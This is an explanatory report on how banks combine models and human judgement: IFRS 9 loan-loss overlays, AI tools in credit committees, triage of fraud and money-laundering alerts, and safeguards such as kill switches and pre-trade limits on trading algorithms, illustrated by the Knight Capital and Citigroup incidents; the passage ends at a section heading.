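Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard that European banks follow, a bank must set money aside for the losses it expects on its loans. This amount, called a provision, reduces the bank's reported profit. The basic estimate is the product of three figures: the chance of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, and the amount owed. For most loans, the bank counts only defaults expected in the next 12 months. If a loan's risk has risen significantly since the bank made it, the bank moves the loan to "Stage 2" and counts expected losses over the loan's remaining life.

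Suppose the bakery's bank has lent £200 million to food shops, including £50 million to bakeries. Its model gives each shop a 3% chance of defaulting in the next year, and the bank would lose 40% of what a defaulting shop owes, so the expected loss is £2.4 million.

Energy prices then jump. The model was trained on years when energy was cheap, so its estimates don't change. The managers first identify who is exposed, and decide that bakeries are, because ovens use so much power. They then estimate the effect. Analysts at the bank recalculate a sample of bakeries' accounts with higher energy bills and conclude that 13% would default if prices stayed high. The managers think there is an even chance that prices will stay high, and that otherwise the default rate would stay at 3%, so their estimate is the average of the two, 8%.

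Finally, the managers decide that the bakeries' risk has risen enough to move the loans to Stage 2. They estimate a 15% chance of default over the loans' remaining life.

| Step | Bakeries | Other food shops | Total provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate | £0.6m | £1.8m | £2.4m |
| After raising the bakeries' one-year risk to 8% | £1.6m | £1.8m | £3.4m |
| After moving the bakeries to Stage 2 | £3.0m | £1.8m | £4.8m |

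The overlay is the £2.4 million difference between the model's estimate and the final provision. If the managers had raised the one-year risk but forgotten about Stage 2, the overlay would have been only £1 million. Unlike when they override a single loan, managers don't have to judge any particular bakery to set the overlay, but a bad energy forecast makes the provision wrong for all the bakeries.

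### What supervisors found

Overlays became common during the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reviewed how 51 of them used overlays in 2022 and repeated the review with figures for the end of 2023. It published the results in *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024).

Overlays made up about a quarter of the provisions on loans that borrowers were still repaying normally, with no sign of a decline since the pandemic. The share at individual banks ranged from zero to 70%, according to the Luxembourg news outlet Delano. The ECB considers an overlay the best response to a new risk when there is too little data for a model, and ignoring the risk the worst.

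But many banks made their overlays badly. About a third relied too much on subjective judgement. Some used "umbrella" overlays, which cover many risks without separating them, so nobody can check whether the estimate for any one risk was right. Others assumed that a forecast of national output would capture everything, but a trade war can bankrupt exporters while the wider economy keeps growing.

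Only 49% of the banks let their overlays affect, even partly, which loans they moved to Stage 2. The rest missed this second step, like the managers in the bakery example, and had lower provisions on average.

The ECB also found signs that overlays served managers' interests. Banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, while model-based provisions showed no such link. A bank can add to an overlay in a good year and release it in a bad one, which makes its profits look steadier than they are. The ECB compared banks at a single date, so its evidence can't prove why any bank chose its overlay. More profitable banks might simply make riskier loans, but then their models should also have produced higher provisions, unless the models missed the extra risk.

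Most of the banks had a regular process for spotting new risks and deciding on overlays. But 44% did not describe a clear division of tasks and barely involved their finance and business units, if at all, so their risk departments largely set the overlays with few outside checks. Loan officers might have noticed the bakeries' energy bills first, and accountants have long experience of estimating losses without a statistical model.

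British supervisors have raised similar concerns. Bailey (2025), *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, a letter from the Prudential Regulation Authority to banks' finance chiefs, encourages banks to define each model's "operating boundaries", the range of economic conditions in which they expect it to work. The food-shop model might be reliable only while energy prices stay within 30% of their past average. If prices rose by 50%, managers would then know to consider an overlay before any bakery defaulted. Some banks had no such boundaries and no plans to set them.

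The letter also reports that British banks had generally reduced their overlays for borrowers squeezed by inflation, in part because many of those borrowers had already felt the effects. An overlay should shrink once the risk has passed or entered the model's data. A bank that never reviews its overlays could be holding money against a risk that has passed, or relying on a temporary fix for a model it should have repaired.

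### AI analysis in front of a credit committee

AI is starting to influence these decisions through the information that committees receive. In July 2026, Lugo interviewed three advisers to American banks for *Banks are using AI to review loans*. They described banks using AI to update borrowers' credit scores, revalue property that secures a loan and compare the terms in loan documents. A loan officer or credit committee still approves the provision.

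The advisers' main explanation is that a bank must be able to show auditors and regulators how it reached the figure, which is hard with an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow. One adviser expects that banks would have to run AI estimates alongside their existing methods for a long time before regulators fully trusted the AI estimates. The interviews concern loan losses, so they don't show how investment committees or boards of directors use AI.

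A committee's signature gives limited protection if the AI has already made a mistake in the file. Suppose an AI tool values the bakery's premises at £60,000 when they are worth £20,000. The bank then estimates its expected loss too low, because it thinks it would recover most of its £50,000 loan after a default. A committee that reviews the total provision for thousands of loans is very unlikely to notice. Someone would have to check a sample of the valuations before they reached the committee.

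### Fluent analysis and slow results

Committees also risk anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or argument they see. A well-written AI report may be especially likely to cause this, because readers often take good writing as a sign of good analysis. Haque and colleagues found that Google's Gemini agent wrote the best reports of the four agents, but its financial forecasts were off by 23.1% on average. xAI's Grok tied for the lowest quality score but had the smallest average error, at 17.5%. Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, but a committee can't judge a forecast by how well the report argues for it.

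Committee members can limit anchoring by writing down their own estimates before they see the AI's, as the German bankers did. They may still move too far towards the AI's estimates once they read its report. But the firm will have a record of what each person thought beforehand, and can later compare the members' estimates with the AI's and with the final decision.

Such comparisons take a long time in strategic work. A lender may learn from thousands of loans a year, but an investment committee makes few decisions and may wait years for the results. If its members improved on the AI 55% of the time, the committee would need nearly 400 independent decisions to distinguish that record clearly from chance. At 20 decisions a year, that would take almost two decades, and by then both the members and the AI would have changed.

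Overlays have the same problem. In a letter, Bailey writes that banks will find it hard to monitor newer models until enough losses have emerged, and asks them to track how their estimates perform before and after managers adjust them. For the food shops, the bank would keep both the model's £2.4 million and the final £4.8 million, and compare each with the losses that follow. It needs both figures to learn anything about the managers' judgement, though a single recession won't settle whether that judgement is good.

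### When many firms use the same analysis

An investor can normally reduce error by averaging the views of several analysts, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Averaging helps less if the analysts all rely on the same AI tool. Suppose ten analysts forecast a share price, each with a typical error of £10. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about £3.20. If a shared tool gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, that error rises to about £7.40.

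American stock research already depends on a few data suppliers, and the rise in FactSet citations shows how quickly analysts can move towards one of them. Shared tools could also weaken the combined model that Cao and colleagues tested, because analysts' forecasts improved it by adding information the AI didn't have. The study's evidence ends in 2018, before analysts had access to today's language models.

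Shared models can make institutions' decisions more alike, and so can people's manual adjustments. Delano reported that managers at some French banks used overlays to keep their provisions close to those of other banks, which offset the differences between the banks' models. If the other banks have all underestimated a risk, an overlay chosen to match them will repeat the mistake.

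## How should people and models share thousands of fraud and money-laundering alerts?

A bank should let a model decide the clear cases and give investigators the ones where review is likely to prevent the most harm. The bank also needs people to check some of the cases the model dismissed, or it won't find out what the model misses. Most experiments on choosing cases for review use simulated investigators. There is less evidence from real banks, but it includes two American enforcement cases in which suspicious activity never reached an investigator.

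### From a transaction to a report

A monitoring system compares each transaction with the customer's past behaviour and other data, then scores how suspicious it looks. If the score is above a threshold, the system adds an alert to a queue for an investigator, who examines the account and decides what to do.

In a fraud case, the bank often holds the payment while an analyst decides whether to release or block it, so she may have only minutes. In a money-laundering case, the money has usually moved already. The analyst either closes the alert or opens a fuller investigation, which may end in a suspicious activity report to the authorities. The two crimes overlap when people known as money mules receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on.

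Banks also get more feedback on their fraud decisions than on their money-laundering decisions. Customers complain about blocked payments, and fraud victims usually report their losses. Nobody complains when a bank overlooks money laundering, so the bank may never learn of the mistake.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the other transactions. That produces 900 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, or 20,880 in total, so 4.3% of the alerts are fraud. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 3,480 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person.

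False alerts outnumber real ones because there are 999 genuine transactions for every fraudulent one. Flagging fewer genuine transactions reduces this imbalance a lot, while catching more fraud barely changes it.

| Frauds caught | Genuine transactions flagged | Alerts | Share that are fraud | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 20,880 | 4.3% | 3,480 |
| 99% | 2% | 20,970 | 4.7% | 3,495 |
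| 90% | 0.2% | 2,898 | 31.1% | 483 |

With the original detector, an investigator sees about 22 false alerts for each real one. If she closed every alert without reading it, she would be right 95.7% of the time, so the bank might not notice unless it planted known frauds in her queue.

### Which alerts are worth an investigator's time

A bank can calculate when a model should defer to a person. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank releases a fraudulent payment, and *B* the cost of blocking a genuine one. Releasing the payment has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. A model acting alone should choose the option with the lower expected cost.

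An investigator makes mistakes too. If she misses a share *m* of frauds and wrongly blocks a share *f* of genuine payments, her expected cost is *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*. With *r* as the cost of the review, the expected gain from sending her the case is

gain = min[*pL*, (1 − *p*)*B*] − [*pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*] − *r*

The bank calculates this gain for every case and drops those where it is zero or negative. It then sends the rest to investigators, starting with the largest gain, until they have no time left. If some reviews take longer than others, it can rank the cases by gain per minute of review.

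In the following example, releasing a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, blocking a genuine payment costs £50, and each review costs £5. Investigators miss 20% of frauds and wrongly block 5% of genuine payments.

| Payment | Chance of fraud | Model's choice | Cost if the model decides | Cost with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: £2,000 | 2% | Release | £40.00 | £15.45 | £24.55 |
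| B: £100 | 30% | Release | £30.00 | £12.75 | £17.25 |
| C: £5,000 | 60% | Block | £20.00 | £606.00 | −£586.00 |
| D: £60 | 5% | Release | £3.00 | £7.98 | −£4.98 |

If an investigator has time for only one case, she should get payment A, even though B is 15 times as likely to be fraud. The bank should block C without a review, because the risk that she releases it by mistake far outweighs the risk of annoying a genuine customer. In practice, she would probably miss fewer than 20% of frauds that look as suspicious as C, so a bank should estimate her error rates separately for different kinds of case.

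The calculation also shows when a team is too small. If payment B goes unreviewed, the bank gives up £17.25, even after subtracting the cost of the review. A bank with many such cases would save money by hiring more reviewers.

This calculation works less well for money laundering. Most of the harm falls on people outside the bank, so a bank that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low. Banks also have a legal duty to report suspicious activity, whether or not looking for it saves them money.

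### Experiments with simulated investigators

People on a team have different strengths, so a deferral system may also have to choose who gets each case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

Their system first estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. A second model estimates how likely each investigator is to judge that case correctly. It learns this from past cases and needs only one person's decision on each, which is what a bank normally has. The system then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's alerts, so that the expected cost of mistakes is as low as possible and no investigator exceeds their limit. If it assigned cases one at a time, it could fill the best investigator's day with work that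 a colleague would have done equally well.

The researchers used a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real applications. The nine investigators were also artificial. The researchers created their decisions by reversing some of the correct answers, with a probability that depended on the details of the application and the investigator's simulated weaknesses.

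Across six scenarios, the system reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In one of the central scenarios, mistakes under the system cost as much as 3.4 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 when the researchers assigned alerts at random and 4.6 when the model decided them all. In another scenario, the system did no better than random assignment because its estimates of which investigators would be right were worse than chance.

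In the experiment, the model and each investigator received about a tenth of the alerts, so people decided nine-tenths of them. The results are therefore better evidence about matching alerts to people than about a bank that can review only a small fraction of its cases.

Later work has made the simulations more realistic. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people who improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire, so each case the system sends them affects how well they handle the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for deferring a case depend on the length of the queue. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates each reviewer's ability during the work instead of using old records.

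None of this shows how much a bank would gain with its own staff. Researchers use simulated experts mainly because real experts' decisions are expensive to collect, as Alves and colleagues explain in a later paper, *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset of simulated fraud investigators, comes with a warning that they cannot replace real ones and that a working system would need to be trained on real people's decisions.

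Such a system could also be unfair to staff. If it sends the hardest alerts to the best investigator, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than her colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for the model.

### When alerts expire

A fraud alert can lose its value if it isn't reviewed quickly. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and the sender's bank can't reverse them. The bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In 2025, the official recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims, largely because criminals had already moved the rest.

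*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system using central bank data. In the simulation, a payment went through if no investigator reached its alert in time. When the team's hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired. Scheduling the same number of hours to match when payments arrived reduced this to 2%, without improving the model.

The researchers also compared two ways of handling high scores. One rule used fixed thresholds, blocking the most suspicious payments automatically and sending the next most suspicious to investigators. The other never blocked payments automatically and raised its alert threshold as the queue grew.

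| Rule | Team | Share of stolen money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds with automatic blocking | 6 investigators | 12% |
| Fixed thresholds with automatic blocking | 3 investigators | 32% |
| Threshold that rises with the queue | 6 investigators | 22% |
| Threshold that rises with the queue | 3 investigators | 31% |

With half the team, 77% of the alerts expired under the fixed rule, compared with 12% under the rule that adjusted to the queue. The fixed rule lost its advantage because it kept sending people alerts they had no time to open.

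Automatic blocking also needs a good detector. With the weakest one Zeimarani and colleagues tested, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 genuine payments, and the total cost was 7.8 times the money at risk from fraud. The loss figures in the table are probably too optimistic, because the simulation assumes that every bank in Brazil follows the same rule and can stop mules from passing the money on.

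### What happened at banks that used AI

Some of the most detailed evidence involving real investigators comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by OCBC employees, describes a model the bank uses to find money mules. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and investigators can examine about 100. A language model then turns the main reasons for each high score into a short explanation for the investigator.

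Under the bank's old rules, investigators confirmed 61% of alerts as mules. With the new system, they confirmed 89%, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That implies that confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

The new system had been running for only a month, and the investigators who received the alerts also decided whether they were correct. They had read the explanation of why each customer looked suspicious, so automation bias could have raised the 89% figure. The explanations were sometimes wrong. In a test of three language models on 20 alerts, common errors included exaggerating how much a fact had affected the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. The bank chose the most accurate of the three, and people periodically check its explanations.

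Zhang and colleagues estimate that about one in five mules scored below the alert threshold. They calculated this from cases people had reviewed, so the true share could be higher. A lower threshold would catch more mules but produce more alerts than the team could handle.

The Financial Stability Board describes a different division of labour at a large international bank. An AI agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud. According to the Board, fraud losses in the first six months of the bank's 2026 financial year were over 20% lower than a year earlier, partly thanks to the agent. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the bank or among criminals may account for some of the fall.

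Reviewing rules takes far less time than reviewing alerts, but each approval has a larger effect. If a new rule wrongly flags 0.1% of a million payments, it adds 1,000 alerts, or about 167 hours of work at 10 minutes each. The fraud team can estimate the extra work beforehand by running the rule on past payments.

### When staffing sets the threshold

Every bank can investigate only a limited number of alerts, so it risks setting the alert threshold to fit its staffing levels and then ignoring evidence of what it is missing. U.S. Bank did this for years, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau.

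U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring system. In 2012 it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets, and an employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts investigators worked on was "based solely on staffing levels". Another rule stopped the system from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was.

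The bank's investigators regularly checked for this problem by examining a sample of cases just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, staff found that, on average, half the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

A later review of only part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 overdue reports, on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million. The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had warned it several times not to base its monitoring on the size of its staff.

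A deferral rule that stops "when capacity is used" could repeat this mistake if managers never reconsider the capacity. OCBC's threshold also reflects how many cases its team can handle, but the bank estimates how many mules the threshold misses, which gives managers a reason to expand the team if that number is too high.

### Alerts that the system closed by itself

A bank can also keep its threshold low and use a second system to close some of the alerts. Community Federal Savings Bank in New York did this badly, and the OCC published a *Consent Order* against it in May 2026. The bank had about $866 million in assets and provided accounts for the payments company Wise, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

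The OCC found that the bank's payments business had grown quickly since 2020, but that the bank had not adjusted its alert thresholds to the new risks. The bank's triage system closed "a very high percentage" of all the alerts it received, and faults in its logic, data and method caused it to close alerts that needed further review. The OCC also found that staffing was weak and that an internal auditor had failed to identify the weaknesses. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings and had begun to make corrections.

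The order doesn't give the percentage or establish whether the triage system used AI, and a simple set of rules could have failed in the same way. But the case shows how automatic closure can make a queue look under control when it isn't, because alerts closed by mistake don't appear in a backlog as they would if an overworked team hadn't reached them. The bank must now hire an independent consultant to look for suspicious activity that it failed to report.

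### Finding the cases that nobody saw

The detector in the earlier example missed 100 frauds among the 979,120 transactions it didn't flag, or about one in 9,800. If investigators checked 1,000 of those transactions at random, they would probably find no fraud. Sampling just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did, finds missed cases much faster. But it can't reveal a new kind of crime that the model scores as completely safe, so a bank needs some random checks as well.

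*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes using random checks to decide how much to automate. The bank groups cases by score and lets the model approve or block those in a group only if recent checks show that the model's error rate there is low enough. Older checks count for less because fraud may have changed since. People decide the remaining cases.

The checks use up some of the time that automation saves. Deng tested the method on three public datasets with simulated checks. In the dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, the model decided 81% of cases, but people still reviewed 43% of all cases. More than half of those reviews were checks on decisions the model had already made. But with too few checks, it took longer to gather enough evidence to automate anything.

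Deng also proves that past checks can't guarantee a low error rate today unless the bank assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, yet one could now be making only correct automatic decisions and the other only wrong ones. The bank has to choose that limit itself, and if it underestimates the pace of change, it may automate cases that are no longer safe.

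Investigators' mistakes can make the model worse over time. Suppose they wrongly clear 20% of the 900 frauds the detector flags. If the bank treats those 180 cases and the 100 the detector missed as legitimate, its records will contain 280 frauds with the wrong label. A model that learns from these records will give similar frauds lower scores, so fewer of them will reach an investigator who might correct the mistake.

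The risk is greatest for money laundering, because no victim is likely to tell the bank about its error. A bank can have a second investigator review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first investigator's decision. It can also use evidence from outside the bank. OCBC trains its model partly on police orders to seize suspected criminal money. These orders don't depend on its investigators' judgement, but they may arrive long after the money has gone.

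## Can a person stop a trading algorithm in time?

A person can rarely stop a faulty trading algorithm before it does damage, but automatic limits can because they act before an order reaches the market. When those limits are missing or badly set, the size of the loss depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem and works out how to stop it. This took 45 minutes at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 and about 14 minutes at Citigroup in London in 2022.

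### Five ways to stop a trade

A trading algorithm often starts with one large instruction, called a parent order, and splits it into many small child orders that it sends to exchanges. A firm or an exchange can step in at several points, which the table lists roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Safeguard | What it does | Is a person needed at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order that is too large or too far from the market price | No |
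| Automatic halt | Disables an algorithm after, say, a set number of repeated trades | No, but a person must restart it |
| Kill switch | Cancels orders that haven't yet been carried out | Usually |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading on an exchange after a sharp price move | No |
| Cancellation of trades | Undoes trades after they have taken place | Usually |

People choose the settings for all of these in advance. Only the kill switch and trade cancellations normally depend on someone's judgement during an emergency.

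A circuit breaker can act faster than a trader, but only after prices have moved far enough to trigger it. American exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. Citigroup's error coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad European index, which would not have triggered a halt with a 7% threshold. European exchanges can also pause trading in a single share, but a firm may lose a lot of money before that happens.

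Exchanges also have some power over individual firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have policies for managing volatility, suspending a firm's access and cancelling orders and trades. A venue must also have its own kill switch, which it can use at a firm's request, according to the text published by Better Regulation.

Cancelling trades afterwards is the least satisfactory remedy because it helps the firm that made the mistake partly at the expense of people who did nothing wrong. Someone who bought shares at an unusually low price may already have sold them, or may have relied on the purchase to offset another risk.

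### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how a small mistake in a software update nearly destroyed the firm's finances.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for orders from ordinary investors. It wrote new code for its order router, the system that splits parent orders and sends the child orders to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg.

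Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

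From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, the day the programme began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

The seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of child orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router.

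Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their main monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or alert them when the account exceeded it, and the screen's figures lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology staff then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. That left those servers with the old code, so new customer orders set off Power Peg on them too.

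When Knight stopped the router, the firm had unwanted holdings worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other stocks, and would have to buy them back. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or roughly $170,000 for each second of the 45 minutes.

### What could have stopped Knight's router

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router within a second.

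A well-prepared person could also have prevented most of the loss. If an alarm had sounded after five seconds and someone had needed another minute to disconnect the router, Knight would have lost about $11 million at its average rate of loss. That is far more than it would have lost with an automatic block, but less than 3% of what it actually lost.

Nobody disconnected the router that quickly, partly because Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, Knight's staff kept looking for the cause while the firm lost $10 million a minute.

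Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

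### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had many more safeguards than Knight when one of its London traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

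The trader then checked the basket's value, but looked at only one field. A data feed had failed, and the software had filled in a price of −1 for each unit, so the field showed −58,000,000. This looked right to someone expecting to sell $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, Citigroup's other British regulator, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed all at once without reading the full list. A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

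The table shows what stopped the orders. The values are those of whole orders, including any part that Citigroup had already sold.

| Safeguard | Orders stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Soft blocks | 0 | $0 |
| Hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejections because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

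The selling algorithm spread its orders over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to find the mistake. At 9:07, about ten minutes after selling began, the trader opened a risk report and saw that the desk's position was wrong and changing fast. It took several attempts to cancel the orders, and the last order stopped at 9:10:30. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the algorithm, and the bank lost $48 million.

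Two other teams could have caught the error sooner. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually dealt with outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. While prices fell, its staff called other desks and read the news to find out why. A filter hid nearly all the alerts from the second team, which emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

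The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failures especially serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

### Why the blocks worked better than the warnings

A warning works only if the person who receives it stops to think. Citigroup's trader believed the order was for $58 million and had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm it. The one fact that mattered was the size of the whole basket, and the long list of warnings made it harder to spot. The warning meant to show the basket's size couldn't, because of the missing data.

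But how well a block works depends on how it is set. Citigroup's hard block applied to single orders above $2 billion, and the orders that got past it averaged about $670 million. The firm had no hard block on the value of a whole basket in London, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. In 2022, the New York limit was $4 billion, and the same limit in London would have cancelled all the orders before any reached the market.

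Citigroup had also weakened a control that automatically suspended an order if the share price moved 5% after the order arrived. The firm raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the error. Within two weeks of the error, it restored the 5% threshold, added the $4 billion basket limit and reduced the limit on single orders to $250 million.

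There was a good reason to raise the 5% setting, because strict limits also stop legitimate trades, especially when prices are moving a lot. A warning makes sense for an order that is unusual but plausible, since the trader may know about a large client trade that isn't in the system. A block is better for an order that nobody at the firm could have a good reason to send, such as a $444 billion basket.

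### What American and European rules require

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls that reject orders if they exceed the firm's credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these financial limits itself and review them at least once a year. The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch, though the SEC's findings against Knight suggest that a broker needs a plan for disconnecting a faulty system.

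In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing two other trading rules and amending Rule 15c3-5 to match, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). The 2011 text of Rule 15c3-5 mentions either of them only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the amendment would probably leave the limits on orders as they are.

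European law is more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm and trader behind each one. The firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages it sends to an exchange. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. This automatic shutdown might have stopped Power Peg even if nobody at Knight had noticed the problem.

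The regulation also requires both the trader and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens. Alerts must appear within five seconds. A firm can send an order that its limits have blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and the risk team must check the order and a designated person must approve it.

Some firms had interpreted these requirements loosely. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, European regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls and found that the controls varied widely and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore explains how ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, thinks national regulators should apply the law, though the guidance is not binding.

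ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. A block doesn't count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. ESMA suggests that traders should have to do something active to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. That might have exposed the mistake at Citigroup.

ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, to each child order and to the running total of child orders. The running total matters because each child order can look normal even when together they far exceed what the customer asked for, as they did at Knight.

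According to the briefing, some firms now use machine learning or generative AI to decide when to trade, and pass the signals to a conventional algorithm that sends the orders. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks from these AI signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small updates to a model can add up to a major untested change. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, so most of the relevant controls come from trading law.

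Britain kept its own version of the EU regulation after Brexit. The FCA reviewed a sample of firms that trade with their own money. The law firm CMS reports that most understood the rules well, but that their compliance varied significantly.

### When stopping causes a loss

A kill switch cancels orders, but it doesn't reverse completed trades. When Knight finally stopped its router, it still had more than $6 billion of unwanted positions. Selling them quickly could push prices down and increase the loss, while waiting would leave the firm exposed to later price changes.

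Stopping an algorithm can also leave a hedge unfinished. Suppose a bank has promised a client the gains on £10 million of shares, and uses an algorithm to buy the same shares so that it can pay. If someone stops the algorithm after it has bought £6 million, the bank is unprotected on the other £4 million. A 5% rise in the shares would then cost the bank £200,000, even if the algorithm had been working properly.

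Citigroup lost money in a similar way in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The two orders would have cancelled each other out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its size limit.

Staff saw the rejected purchase first. They split it in two and managed to send an order for 2 million shares before the market closed. They saw the rejected sale too late. The large purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended, but Citigroup's monitoring system didn't show staff that the two orders belonged together.

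Somebody therefore has to understand a firm's positions before turning an algorithm off, and be able to manage them afterwards. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to plan for this, including times when staff are unavailable. Firms must have another way to manage open orders and positions, and must test their plans every year. Citigroup's experience on a public holiday suggests that a firm should include its substitute staff in those tests.

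### When many firms stop at once

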